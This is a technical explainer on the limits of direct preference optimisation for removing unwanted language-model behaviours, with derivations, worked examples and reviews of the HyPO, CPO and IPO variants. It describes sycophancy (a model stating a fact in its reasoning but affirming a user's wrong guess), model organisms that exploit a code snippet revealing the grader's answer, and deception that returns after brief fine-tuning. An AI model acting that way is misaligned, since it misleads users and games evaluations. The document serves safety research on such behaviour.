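# Limits of direct preference optimisation for removing unwanted model behaviours

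## How direct preference optimisation works and what counts as removing a behaviour

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before training, called the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of steering a model towards responses that people like. Developers have since also used DPO to try to remove specific behaviours, such as flattering users or exploiting flaws in the tests that grade the model. They train on pairs in which the rejected response shows the behaviour and the preferred one does not. Whether this removes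 the behaviour or only makes it rarer on the prompts they test depends on what the DPO loss rewards and how they measure the result.

### Probabilities and the ways of training on them

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The sum is the response's log-probability, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. A response is about 2.7 times as likely as another if its log-probability is 1 nat higher, 20 times as likely if it is 3 nats higher, and 22,000 times as likely if it is 10 nats higher.

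Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one model's probabilities are from another's. It is the average, over responses drawn from the first model, of each response's log-probability under the first model minus its log-probability under the second. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models assign the same probability to every response. Because the average is taken over the first model's responses, a response that model almost never gives has little effect on it.

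Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce target responses token by token. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the target, so every update makes the target more likely. The data includes no examples of what to avoid. Instruction tuning is SFT on pairs of instructions and good answers.

In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a reward function or a person scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares each score with an estimate from a second network, the value function, and raises the response's probability if the score is above the estimate or lowers it if the score is below. Its clipped objective, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), removes the incentive to push the ratio of new to old probability outside a narrow band around 1. *Reinforcement Learning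 from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) saves memory by omitting the value function. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt and measures each reward against the group's mean and standard deviation. The version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) keeps PPO's clipping and subtracts a KL penalty for distance from a reference model.

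### From a reward to a loss

The derivation of DPO starts where RLHF starts, with a reward r(x, y) for giving response y to prompt x. Write π(y | x) for the probability that a model gives y, and π_ref(y | x) for the reference model's probability. RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

E is the average over prompts in the dataset and responses that π generates. The regularisation strength β, a positive number, is the penalty subtracted from the reward for each nat of distance from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward is accurate only on text like that of the reference model, and because without a penalty the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

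This problem has an exact solution, which earlier work had already found:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

The probability that the best model, π_opt, gives a response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of those products over all possible responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. This model is the optimum because the objective for a single prompt can be written as β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π_opt ). The choice of π affects only the KL divergence, which is smallest when π equals π_opt. Z(x) covers every text the model could write, so even estimating it takes a lot of computation, which had made the formula hard to use.

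Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

A fine-tuned model can be read as defining an implicit reward function. The reward for a response is β times the change in its log-probability (in nats) due to fine-tuning, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last ingredient is a model of how people choose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, a judge picks response y_w over response y_l with probability σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ). Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so the term that nobody could compute cancels. Replace π_opt with π_θ, the model in training with its adjustable weights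 θ, and what remains is the margin

Δ = [ log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x) ] − [ log π_θ(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x) ],

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. The margin counts how many nats training has added to the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. The DPO loss for a single pair is

L = −log σ( βΔ ),

and training minimises its average over all pairs. This is the ordinary loss of a two-way classifier. It needs no separate reward model, and the model generates nothing while it trains.

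Two steps in the derivation are a poor fit for removing a behaviour. First, the Bradley–Terry model describes judges who sometimes pick the worse response, but a developer who builds pairs against a habit puts the habit on the rejected side every time. Under the model, no finite difference in reward makes one response win every time, so the loss approaches zero only as Δ grows without limit. Second, the exact solution covers every possible response, while the loss compares only two for each prompt. *RAISED* (2026), a study of defences against malicious instructions hidden in the text that an AI agent reads, notes that DPO therefore does not directly match the trained model to the original one, despite the KL penalty in its derivation, and that a growing margin does not guarantee that the preferred response keeps its likelihood.

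### A pair built against sycophancy

Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) gives an example from QwQ-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Asked a neutral question, the model correctly says that Concorde was assembled at Filton. Tang and Khanna then add a system prompt, the standing instruction that an operator gives a model, telling it to please the user. When the user ventures a wrong guess, the model still states the correct location in its reasoning but affirms the guess in its answer.

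A DPO pair against this habit uses the pressured prompt, which contains the instruction to please, the question and the guess. If the guess is Weybridge, the rejected response might be "Yes, it was Weybridge, well remembered" and the preferred response "It was Filton, near Bristol". Both are paired with the pressured prompt because the model already answers the neutral question honestly. Tang and Khanna take both responses from the model itself, the rejected one from the pressured prompt and the preferred one from the bare question, and keep a case only if the answer changes from true to false under pressure. For QwQ-32B, 36.5 per cent of 7,268 candidates passed this filter. For the other model they studied, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 17.6 per cent passed.

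In an invented example, the reference model gives the flattering answer a log-probability of −6 nats and the honest one −9. After some training, these become −10 and −8. The honest answer has gained 1 nat and the flattering one has lost 4, so Δ = 1 − (−4) = 5. With β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, βΔ is 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. Before the first update, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so Δ is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, however strongly the model leaned towards flattery. At Δ = 50, the loss would be under 0.01 and updates would be close to negligible, which is called saturation. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a variant for making models forget, uses only the rejected answer from such a pair.

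For the original DPO method, Rafailov and colleagues used a reference model that had already been through SFT. Where none was available, they made one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so that the reference model already produced text close to what they wanted. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely used implementation, instead defaults to the model as it was before DPO began. In a removal run, that model has the unwanted habit, and training measures all progress relative to it.

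### Suppression, removal and three tests

Suppressing a behaviour means lowering its rate on a set of test prompts. Removing it also requires that the behaviour not return easily and that the model keep its other abilities. Tang and Khanna take these three tests from machine unlearning, the field that tries to make a trained model forget particular data. Researchers in that field work with a forget set, the examples whose effect they want to erase, and a retain set, on which the model should stay as it was. With a behaviour such as sycophancy, the aim is to erase a link between a situation and a response while preserving the model's factual knowledge, such as where Concorde was built.

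The failure rate must be measured on held-out prompts, which are new to the model and not near-copies of training prompts. Tang and Khanna's source of sycophancy questions repeats many of them, so they separated training from test material by question rather than by row. They sample three answers to each prompt and count a failure if any of them asserts the false claim. They score only the visible answer, because a reasoning trace that states the truth would hide the failure if the model then gave in. These choices affect the measured rate considerably, so rates from different studies are rarely directly comparable. For example, if a model gives in on one answer out of ten and its answers are independent, it fails about 27 per cent of items under a three-sample rule and 10 per cent under a one-sample rule.

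General benchmarks can almost entirely miss the abilities a model loses in fine-tuning. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data. Its scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following barely changed (+0.4 and +0.7 per cent), but its robustness across languages dropped by 16.4 per cent. Removing a behaviour also has side effects. Tang and Khanna found that some methods removed deception by teaching the model to ignore the system prompt altogether, so it no longer followed harmless instructions or kept secrets when told to. Neither the rate of deception nor a standard benchmark would have revealed these failures.

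**Whether the behaviour returns.** To test this, the researcher trains the repaired model a little further and measures again. One version is an attack that uses examples of the bad behaviour as training data. Tang and Khanna report that ten steps of this can restore most of the deception that their more effective methods had removed. The same ten steps were far less able to induce caving on questions where the original model had never caved, so some of the old habit evidently remained in the repaired model. Without this comparison, the restored deception might mean little, since one can teach a model almost anything.

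The milder version of the test uses training unrelated to the behaviour, as an ordinary developer might do after a clean-up. The *suppression hierarchy* project uses this version. The researchers first build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. In one of them, a code snippet placed before a multiple-choice question reveals which answer the grader will accept, and the model learns to use the snippet instead of working on the question. The researchers then apply a clean-up method such as SFT, DPO, GRPO or PPO, continue with benign training, and measure the behaviour at every stage. If the behaviour returns under these conditions, that is more worrying than a return under attack, because it can happen without anyone intending it.

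### Why developers use DPO for this

Developers use DPO largely because it needs less computation and memory than RLHF with PPO, which requires a reward model, a value function and new responses from the model throughout training. DPO requires only the pairs and two sets of log-probabilities, one of which comes from a frozen model and can be computed once in advance. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert puts the saving in peak memory at around 50 per cent and fits the core of the loss into four lines of code. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also lists more stable training as an advantage. DPO also works better than simply raising the log-probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the other, with no reference model and no limit. When Rafailov and colleagues tried this simpler method on a summarisation task, the model ended up repeating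 the word "when" line after line.

DPO also performed well in the original experiments. GPT-4 preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO's. In a separate comparison, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. However, the models had at most 6 billion parameters, and later comparisons have been less favourable. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, summarises several controlled studies as finding DPO slightly worse than reinforcement learning, probably because it learns from a fixed set of responses produced by other models or earlier versions of the same model. He sees DPO as a way to get a solid model, but not the best one. Recent open models such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 still use it. These results don't directly show whether DPO can remove a behaviour, because a judge can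 prefer a model's responses more often even if the model keeps a particular bad habit.

Thede and colleagues found that DPO tends to disturb a model less than instruction tuning does. They trained seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical data, and tracked changes across 28 benchmarks. Instruction tuning did the most damage throughout. It cut the length of Gemma's answers by 39.3 per cent, whereas the reductions under DPO were at most 6.7 per cent. The main runs used a lower learning rate for DPO, which might have explained the gap, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size matched. Average performance across the benchmarks then fell by 2.7 per cent under DPO and 12.7 per cent under instruction tuning.

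That is good evidence, with some qualifications. The settings list a weight for RPO, a variant that in common implementations adds a supervised term for the preferred response, so the loss may have differed slightly from the plain one derived above. The average also hides changes that matter for safety, such as the Llama models scoring 7.1 per cent worse at refusing unsafe requests after DPO. GRPO also caused little forgetting, about as much as DPO on average, in the medium-sized models on which the researchers tried it.

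Thede and colleagues think the likely cause is DPO's implicit tie to the reference model. In their study, the reference model was a sound general-purpose assistant, so staying close to it was desirable. When the reference model has the unwanted behaviour, staying close to it may also preserve some of that behaviour.

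## The loss rewards a change in relative odds, not a low rate of the behaviour

The DPO loss depends on how much the odds of the unwanted response over the preferred one have fallen relative to the reference model. If the reference model was much more likely to give the unwanted response, those odds can fall far enough to produce a low loss while the trained model is still more likely to give it.

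### The reference gap

The reference gap g is the number of nats by which the reference model favours the rejected response:

g = log π_ref(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x).

Rearranging the definition of Δ gives the trained model's own log-odds:

log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x) = Δ − g.

The preferred response becomes more likely than the rejected one only when Δ exceeds g, but the loss, −log σ(βΔ), depends only on Δ and β. In the invented Concorde example, the reference model favoured the flattering answer by 3 nats and training produced a margin of 5, so the honest answer ended 2 nats ahead. If the reference model had favoured flattery by 14 nats, the same margin would have given the same loss of 0.47, but the flattering answer would still have been 9 nats ahead, or about 8,100 times as likely as the honest one.

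Rafailov and colleagues note that DPO gives a pair more weight the more wrongly the implicit reward orders it. But the implicit reward is measured relative to the reference model, so it orders the pair correctly as soon as Δ is above 0, while the model still gives the unwanted response a higher probability than the preferred one until Δ is above g. An accuracy score computed from implicit rewards has the same flaw, since it counts every pair with a positive Δ as correct.

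In an informal post, *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho observed that when the reference model ranks a pair of responses wrongly, the new model need not rank them correctly and only has to do slightly better than the reference. He also argued that DPO learns almost nothing from such pairs. This holds for the simplified version he analysed, a hinge loss, which is exactly zero once the model matches the reference. The actual DPO loss is smooth and starts at log 2 on every pair, so training does begin to move pairs with a large gap, though it may not move them far enough.

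### A gap of 14 nats

Suppose the reference model favours the unwanted response by 14 nats. The table gives the unwanted response's share of the pair (its probability if the model had to give one of the two responses) and the loss at two values of β.

| Margin Δ (nats) | Unwanted response's share | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9999% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 0.0009 | 0.40 |
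| 14 | 50% | 0.0000008 | 0.22 |
| 21 | 0.1% | under 0.000000001 | 0.12 |

With β = 1, the loss is almost zero halfway to the 14-nat change that would make the two responses equally likely, yet the model still picks the unwanted response over the preferred one about 99.9 per cent of the time. Someone watching the loss curve would think the run had finished. With β = 0.1, the loss is still 0.22, about a third of its starting value, when the two responses become equally likely, so there is still a training signal. How quickly updates shrink, and whether a run of ordinary length reaches 14 nats, are separate questions that depend on β and the amount of training.

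A gap of this size is unremarkable. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the log-odds that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as the reference model, gave between preferred and rejected responses on a version of UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of ranked responses, and found a standard deviation of about 47 nats. Much of that spread may come from length. Every extra token lowers a response's log-probability, so a long answer usually scores below a short one, whatever it contains. A large g on a pair of essays might only mean that the preferred essay is longer. On short answers of similar length, such as "Filton" and "Weybridge", g is a much better guide to what the model will write.

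The share in the table also differs from the rate of the behaviour, which is the total probability of every response that shows the behaviour, in any wording. The loss uses only one such response per pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that losses of this kind control the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair without fixing either probability.

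### What the optimum looks like

The fading loss is a problem of getting to the optimum. It is also worth asking whether the optimum itself is free of the behaviour. Dividing the exact solution for π_opt by itself, for two responses to the same prompt, removes Z(x):

π_opt(y_w | x) / π_opt(y_l | x) = [ π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] · exp( ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β ).

At the optimum, the model's odds of giving the preferred response rather than the dispreferred one are the reference model's odds multiplied by the exponential of the reward difference over β. The margin, which is the increase in log-odds over the reference model, is therefore the reward difference divided by β, in nats. The preferred response becomes the more likely of the two only if this margin is larger than g, the reference model's log-odds in favour of the dispreferred response.

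If rewards are finite, any response that has a positive probability in the reference model also has one in the best model, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. The response can still become very rare. A reward difference of 1 divides the odds of the rejected response by about 22,000 when β is 0.1, but only by 7.4 when β is 0.5.

The same formula shows why an equal improvement can leave very different rates of the behaviour. In the simplest case, all responses with the behaviour share one reward and all the others share a reward 5β higher. At the optimum, the odds of the behaviour then fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, which is a drop of 5 nats in log-odds. That drop would take a model that misbehaved half the time to 0.7 per cent, but a model that misbehaved 99 per cent of the time only to 40 per cent.

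Developers rarely know the reward difference, but they can think of it in terms of how consistent the labels are. Suppose the labels favour y_w with probability p and y_l the rest of the time. The average loss on the pair is

−p log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) log σ(−βΔ),

and its slope is zero where σ(βΔ) = p. The optimal margin is therefore logit(p) / β, where logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) ). For p = 0.95 the logit is 2.9, which gives an optimal margin of 29 nats at β = 0.1 and 5.9 nats at β = 0.5.

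With a gap of 14 nats, the wanted response finishes about 15 nats ahead at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.5 the unwanted one is still about 8 nats ahead even in a perfectly trained model. Further training on the same labels would not change that. With labels this consistent, the optimum favours the wanted response only if β is below about 0.21.

### Labels that always point the same way

Data built against a behaviour normally has no contrary labels, so the preferred response wins with probability 1, and the logit of that probability is infinite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that such labels imply an infinite difference in reward, so the closed-form solution gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty has less effect the closer the labels are to unanimous.

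Small samples produce the same result even when opinion is divided. In an example from Azar and colleagues, people prefer one response 80 per cent of the time, but a handful of labels may all agree. Three independent labels would all agree on about half of such pairs, and most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so there is never any disagreement to record. Azar and colleagues think RLHF suffers less because its separate reward model tends to underfit, and so never reaches the infinite rewards that would fit the data exactly. DPO loses this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

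They regard this as overfitting, which is fair for general preference data. For removing a behaviour it is closer to good news, because the loss on the training pairs always favours moving Δ past g, even when g is large and β is high. If a run on one-sided labels ends with the unwanted response still ahead, it is because training stopped, or its updates became too small, before Δ reached g. The usual advice about early stopping is therefore reversed here. Azar and colleagues mention it as a way to limit overfitting, but it can also leave Δ short of g.

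Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed as a remedy, also rewards a change in relative odds. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, which is smallest when the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one have risen by 1/(2τ) nats from the reference model's, where τ plays the role of β. This keeps the model near its reference even when the labels are unanimous, as they intended. They tested IPO on small bandit problems, in which a policy picks among a few options, and not on language models. At τ = 0.1 the target is a rise of 5 nats, so if the reference model favours the unwanted response by 14 nats, a model that hits the target exactly still prefers that response. Unlike with DPO, unlimited training would not change this. A developer would have to set τ below about 0.036 to aim past the gap.

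### Premature satisfaction and the clipped reference

Two papers from 2026 change the loss to deal with the reference gap. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call a pair pessimistic if the reference model prefers the rejected response (g is positive). On such pairs, the updates shrink once the model has improved on its reference, even though it still ranks the pair wrongly, a failure they call premature satisfaction. In their example, β is 1, the reference model favours the rejected response by 3 nats and the trained model still favours it by 1. DPO then gives the pair a weight of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.73 if the reference had been neutral.

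One study measured how often a reference model prefers the rejected response by scoring UltraFeedback with three versions of Llama-3-8B: the raw model, one after SFT, and one also trained with SimPO, a preference method that uses no reference model. Better models preferred the rejected response less often, but even the SimPO model did so on about 45 per cent of pairs, so choosing a better reference only partly solves the problem. The scores are whole-response log-probabilities with no correction for length, so some of the 45 per cent probably reflects long preferred answers.

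Their fix, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), changes one line of code. Where the reference model already prefers the right response, the loss is the same as in DPO. Where it prefers the wrong one, HyPO treats the reference as neutral, which amounts to the loss

−log σ( β(Δ − g) ).

This loss depends on the trained model's actual log-odds. In the 14-nat example with β = 1, the loss at Δ = 7 is 7.0 instead of 0.0009. If labels favour y_w with probability p, the optimal margin also changes, to g + logit(p)/β, so the preferred response ends up more likely than the rejected one at any β, provided p is above one half.

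The cleanest evidence comes from a comparison in which Yuan and colleagues changed only the loss, training the same SFT version of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback for one epoch at β = 0.01 with DPO and with HyPO. Ranking held-out pairs by its own probabilities, the DPO model was correct on 55.9 per cent and the HyPO model on 60.4 per cent. A judge model preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's 55.9 per cent of the time. Another obvious fix, adding to DPO an SFT term for the preferred response, raised correct ranking only to 56.3 per cent.

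That is a real improvement, though about 40 per cent of pairs remain in the wrong order. Premature satisfaction may not be the main reason for the improvement. At β = 0.01 the DPO loss falls very slowly. Even on a pair with a gap of 47 nats, it would still be 0.49 when the two responses became equally likely, compared with 0.69 at the start, so DPO was still training on these pairs. HyPO gives them more weight from the first step, and that alone could account for the gain.

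The paper reports an average relative improvement of 41.2 per cent over DPO on two chat benchmarks, but only part of this comes from clipping the reference. Those runs also used a reference model already trained with SimPO and required the model to clear a constant extra margin of 10 nats on every pair. When Yuan and colleagues removed both additions from the Llama-3 runs, the average score fell by 4.2 points. Standard DPO scored 8.9 points below the full version, so clipping the reference accounts for roughly half of the advantage.

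HyPO took about as much computing time as DPO in the controlled comparison (7.1 hours against 7.2). But Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that where a label is wrong and the reference model was right to disagree, HyPO pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than DPO would. Some models also did worse at arithmetic after HyPO than after DPO. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 74.8 per cent before preference training, 73.5 after DPO and 70.3 after HyPO. The SFT version of Llama-3-8B scored 54.7 after DPO and 49.7 after HyPO. The two methods were within about a point of each other on Mistral models, and HyPO's average over six general tests was higher than DPO's in three of four settings.

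HyPO can also make training less stable when the goal is to remove a behaviour. It keeps the reference model for pairs the reference gets right and drops it for pairs it gets wrong, a compromise designed for mixed data. A dataset aimed at one entrenched habit, such as an exploit that researchers have implanted on purpose, may consist almost entirely of pairs the reference gets wrong. HyPO would then drop the reference for almost every pair and lose whatever stability it provided. Yuan and colleagues themselves argue that training without a reference is less robust. A developer could restore some of that stability by adding pairs from ordinary tasks that the reference handles well, but Yuan and colleagues did not test this.

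### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

Yang and colleagues approach the gap from theory. DPO's appeal rests partly on the claim that it has the same optimum as RLHF. They argue that this holds only under a condition that the original derivation never states, which is that the RLHF optimum must itself prefer the response that people prefer. In terms of the gap, the condition is

g < ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β

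for every pair in the data. Their main theorem says that the two methods are equivalent if this holds and pursue different objectives if it fails. In the second case there is a range of models, those with Δ between 0 and g, which have improved on the reference and still prefer the wrong response. Yang and colleagues call this range the undesirable solution space, and argue that DPO can get stuck in it because its updates weaken as Δ grows.

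The first half of the proof assumes that the condition holds. The RLHF optimum then reproduces the Bradley–Terry preference probabilities, they argue, which makes it a stationary point of the DPO loss. Because that loss is convex in the log-odds, this point is also the minimum. In the second half, they take the RLHF optimum on a pair that breaks the condition and, for a small ε, multiply the preferred response's probability by e^ε and the rejected one's by e^(−ε) before rescaling. This raises the log-odds by 2ε and lowers the DPO loss on the pair, so the RLHF optimum was not the DPO minimum.

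The second half proves less than the theorem needs. It counts only labels that favour y_w, and with such labels a tilt lowers the DPO loss on any pair, including those where g is small or negative. In this argument, DPO and RLHF differ because the labels are one-sided, which Azar and colleagues had already identified, and not because of the size of the gap. Azar and colleagues also show that the two methods share an optimum, with no condition on g, when labels come in both directions in the proportions that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The theorem's "only if" is therefore hard to accept as stated.

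The practical warning holds despite this objection. When the condition fails, the RLHF optimum also leaves the unwanted response ahead, as Yang and colleagues say in an appendix. They defend this as the correct trade-off between reward and distance from the reference, which a developer can diagnose and adjust through β. They concede in another appendix that DPO always pushes the log-odds upwards and has its optimum at infinity. When labels are unanimous, DPO therefore has the better target for removal, but the danger is that training falls short of it. A developer can't detect this from the loss curve, which falls smoothly throughout.

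Yang and colleagues also report that 45.5 per cent of pairs break their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This figure is a poor measure of rewards. The average reward difference divided by β was 0.20 nats, so the average difference was 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.02 means that the judge picks the preferred response 50.5 per cent of the time. Scores that close together can hardly be on the scale the theory requires. The figure is in effect the share of pairs on which the reference model prefers the rejected response, and it agrees closely with what Yuan and colleagues found.

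### Constrained preference optimisation and its price

To correct the problem, Yang and colleagues add a term to the RLHF objective that directly rewards a higher log-probability for y_w than for y_l, with strength γ. A derivation like that of DPO then gives the loss of constrained preference optimisation (CPO):

−log σ( βΔ − γ [ 1/π_ref(y_w | x) + 1/π_ref(y_l | x) ] ).

The subtracted term forces the model to build up a larger margin before the loss becomes small, and the extra margin is greatest where the reference model gave both responses a low probability. If γ is large enough, the optimum favours the preferred response on every pair in the dataset. The required γ depends on the worst pair and on the true rewards, which nobody knows, so in practice a developer has to tune it.

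The formula as written does not work on real text. In the Concorde example, the two log-probabilities of −6 and −9 make the bracketed term about 8,500. With γ = 0.25, the value Yang and colleagues used, and β = 0.1, the model would need a margin of more than 20,000 nats to bring the loss back to log 2. Longer answers would require a vastly larger margin. Any working implementation must therefore rescale the probabilities, for instance by averaging over tokens, and the guarantee for the original formula may not hold for the rescaled version.

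The experiment closest to removing a behaviour starts from a deliberately damaged reference model. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the data, then trained it on the rest with DPO or CPO. Judged against a fixed baseline and corrected for length, DPO's win rates were 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0 per cent at the three levels of damage, and CPO's were 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3 per cent. During training, the share of pairs in the undesirable range first rose under both methods. It then fell quickly under CPO, but under DPO many pairs stayed just short of the point where the preferred response overtakes the rejected one.

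This result supports the claim that a handicap helps when the reference model has learned the wrong thing. CPO scored 34.0 with an undamaged reference and the same judge, so the result does not support Yang and colleagues' suggestion that CPO is unaffected by a bad reference. It also does not measure any particular behaviour. Reducing low-quality answers of many kinds is different from removing one specific habit, and a win rate can rise while the habit remains.

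CPO's advantage on an undamaged reference was smaller. It scored 26.6 per cent to DPO's 25.1 on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark used above (with an earlier judge), and 32.6 to 28.9 on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts. The result is sensitive to γ. Length-corrected win rates were 31 to 34 per cent for values from 0.2 to 0.4, but about 26 per cent at 0.15 and below. Yang and colleagues also warn that enforcing the labels more strongly may amplify any biases in them, a drawback much like HyPO's when labels are wrong.

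They propose a second version, E-CPOC, which replaces the soft reward with a hard requirement that the preferred response lead by at least γ nats. On a pair with a clearly positive gap, its loss is approximately

−log σ( β(Δ − g − γ) ),

which is HyPO's loss with a constant extra margin. The two papers thus arrive at nearly the same correction from different directions. Yang and colleagues have not tested E-CPOC, but they did test the clipped reference without the extra margin, and it did much worse than CPO, with a length-corrected win rate of 23.9 per cent against 34.0. They report no DPO run on the undamaged reference with the same judge, so it is unclear whether clipping improved on DPO in their set-up as it did in Yuan and colleagues'. The constant margin seems unlikely to close a difference of ten points, since removing it from HyPO cost only about 1.5.

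## Why updates fade: saturation, regularisation strength and training length

When the labels on a pair are unanimous, the DPO loss never stops favouring a larger margin. Whether Δ gets past the reference gap g in an actual run depends on how hard each update pushes. The push on a pair is the gradient of its loss with respect to the margin:

dL/dΔ = −βσ(−βΔ).

The minus sign means training raises Δ. The gradient's magnitude, βσ(−βΔ), starts at β/2 because Δ is initially 0 and σ(0) is 0.5, and it shrinks roughly as βe^(−βΔ) at large margins.

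β appears twice in this expression. Outside the logistic function it multiplies every step, so a higher β pushes harder. Inside, it determines how soon the push dies away. The push is down to 1 per cent of its starting strength at a margin of 5.3/β nats, which is 5.3 nats at β = 1 and 53 nats at β = 0.1. A run at β = 1 therefore starts out pushing ten times as hard as a run at β = 0.1. By a margin of about 3 nats the two are level, and at 7 nats the run with the lower β pushes 36 times as hard.

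### The margin at which a run stalls

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, worked out what these two effects do together. He assumes that updates on a pair become negligible once the push falls below some tolerance τ (which has nothing to do with the τ in IPO). The tolerance lumps together the noise from training on small batches, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives 1 + e^(βΔ) = β/τ, so the margin at which the run stalls is

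Δ* = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1).

The stopping margin is positive only if β is above 2τ. Kruzhilov calls the range at or below 2τ the dead zone, because even the first push, β/2, is no stronger than the tolerance and the model hardly leaves its starting point. Above 2τ the stopping margin climbs steeply to a peak of about 0.28/τ nats at β ≈ 4.6τ, then declines roughly as log(β/τ)/β. With a fixed learning rate, an intermediate value of β therefore moves the model furthest.

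Kruzhilov tested this on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset with about 36,000 training pairs. He used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimiser, which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. Every run used the same learning rate schedule and lasted six epochs (passes through the data). The table shows part of the sweep, with margins measured on held-out pairs.

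| β | KL from the reference, per token (nats) | Average margin (nats) | Median margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 18 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 70 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 87 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 49 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 15 | 14 |

The peak lies between 0.0025 and 0.003, which puts τ near 0.0006 and the edge of the dead zone near 0.0012. Over a twentyfold range of β, the first gradients of each run were proportional to β to within about 2 per cent, as the formula requires. The runs with the lowest and highest values in the table ended with almost the same average margin, although those values differ by a factor of 400.

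The curve's shape fits well, but Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same sweep, so the fit is only a consistency check. The heights fit less well. At β = 0.0025 the formula allows a margin of about 430 nats, nearly three times the measured average, though Kruzhilov treats this as a ceiling for a single idealised pair. The run at β = 0.0005 still gained 16 nats on average, even though it falls in the dead zone.

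The right-hand side of the table matters most for removing a behaviour, because common settings of β lie there. At β = 0.2 the median pair moved by 14 nats in six epochs, just enough to bring the two responses level in the 14-nat example above. If τ stayed at 0.0006, the ceiling at β = 1 would be 7.4 nats, and no pair with a gap of 14 would ever change order. This extrapolates beyond the sweep, which ended at β = 0.3. The tolerance τ also depends on the learning rate, so it would differ in another set-up.

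### What AdamW hides

Most developers do not train with plain SGD. Hugging Face's trainer uses AdamW by default, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size. If β multiplies every gradient, it multiplies the running estimate too, and the two cancel. The denominator also contains a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero and is not scaled by β. β therefore affects step size only when it is so low that the gradients are comparable to ε.

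Kruzhilov used training logs to estimate the β at which ε halves the steps. Early in training it was about 0.00001 in one set-up and 0.0000007 in another, and both values fell by orders of magnitude as the gradients grew. In runs of Qwen3-4B with AdamW on UltraFeedback, the model stayed near its reference at β = 0.000001 and below but learned normally at 0.001. The dead zone therefore exists under AdamW too, but far below the range of 0.01 to 0.2 that Kruzhilov gives as standard. In that range AdamW largely removes the outer β, and the stopping margin again grows as β falls.

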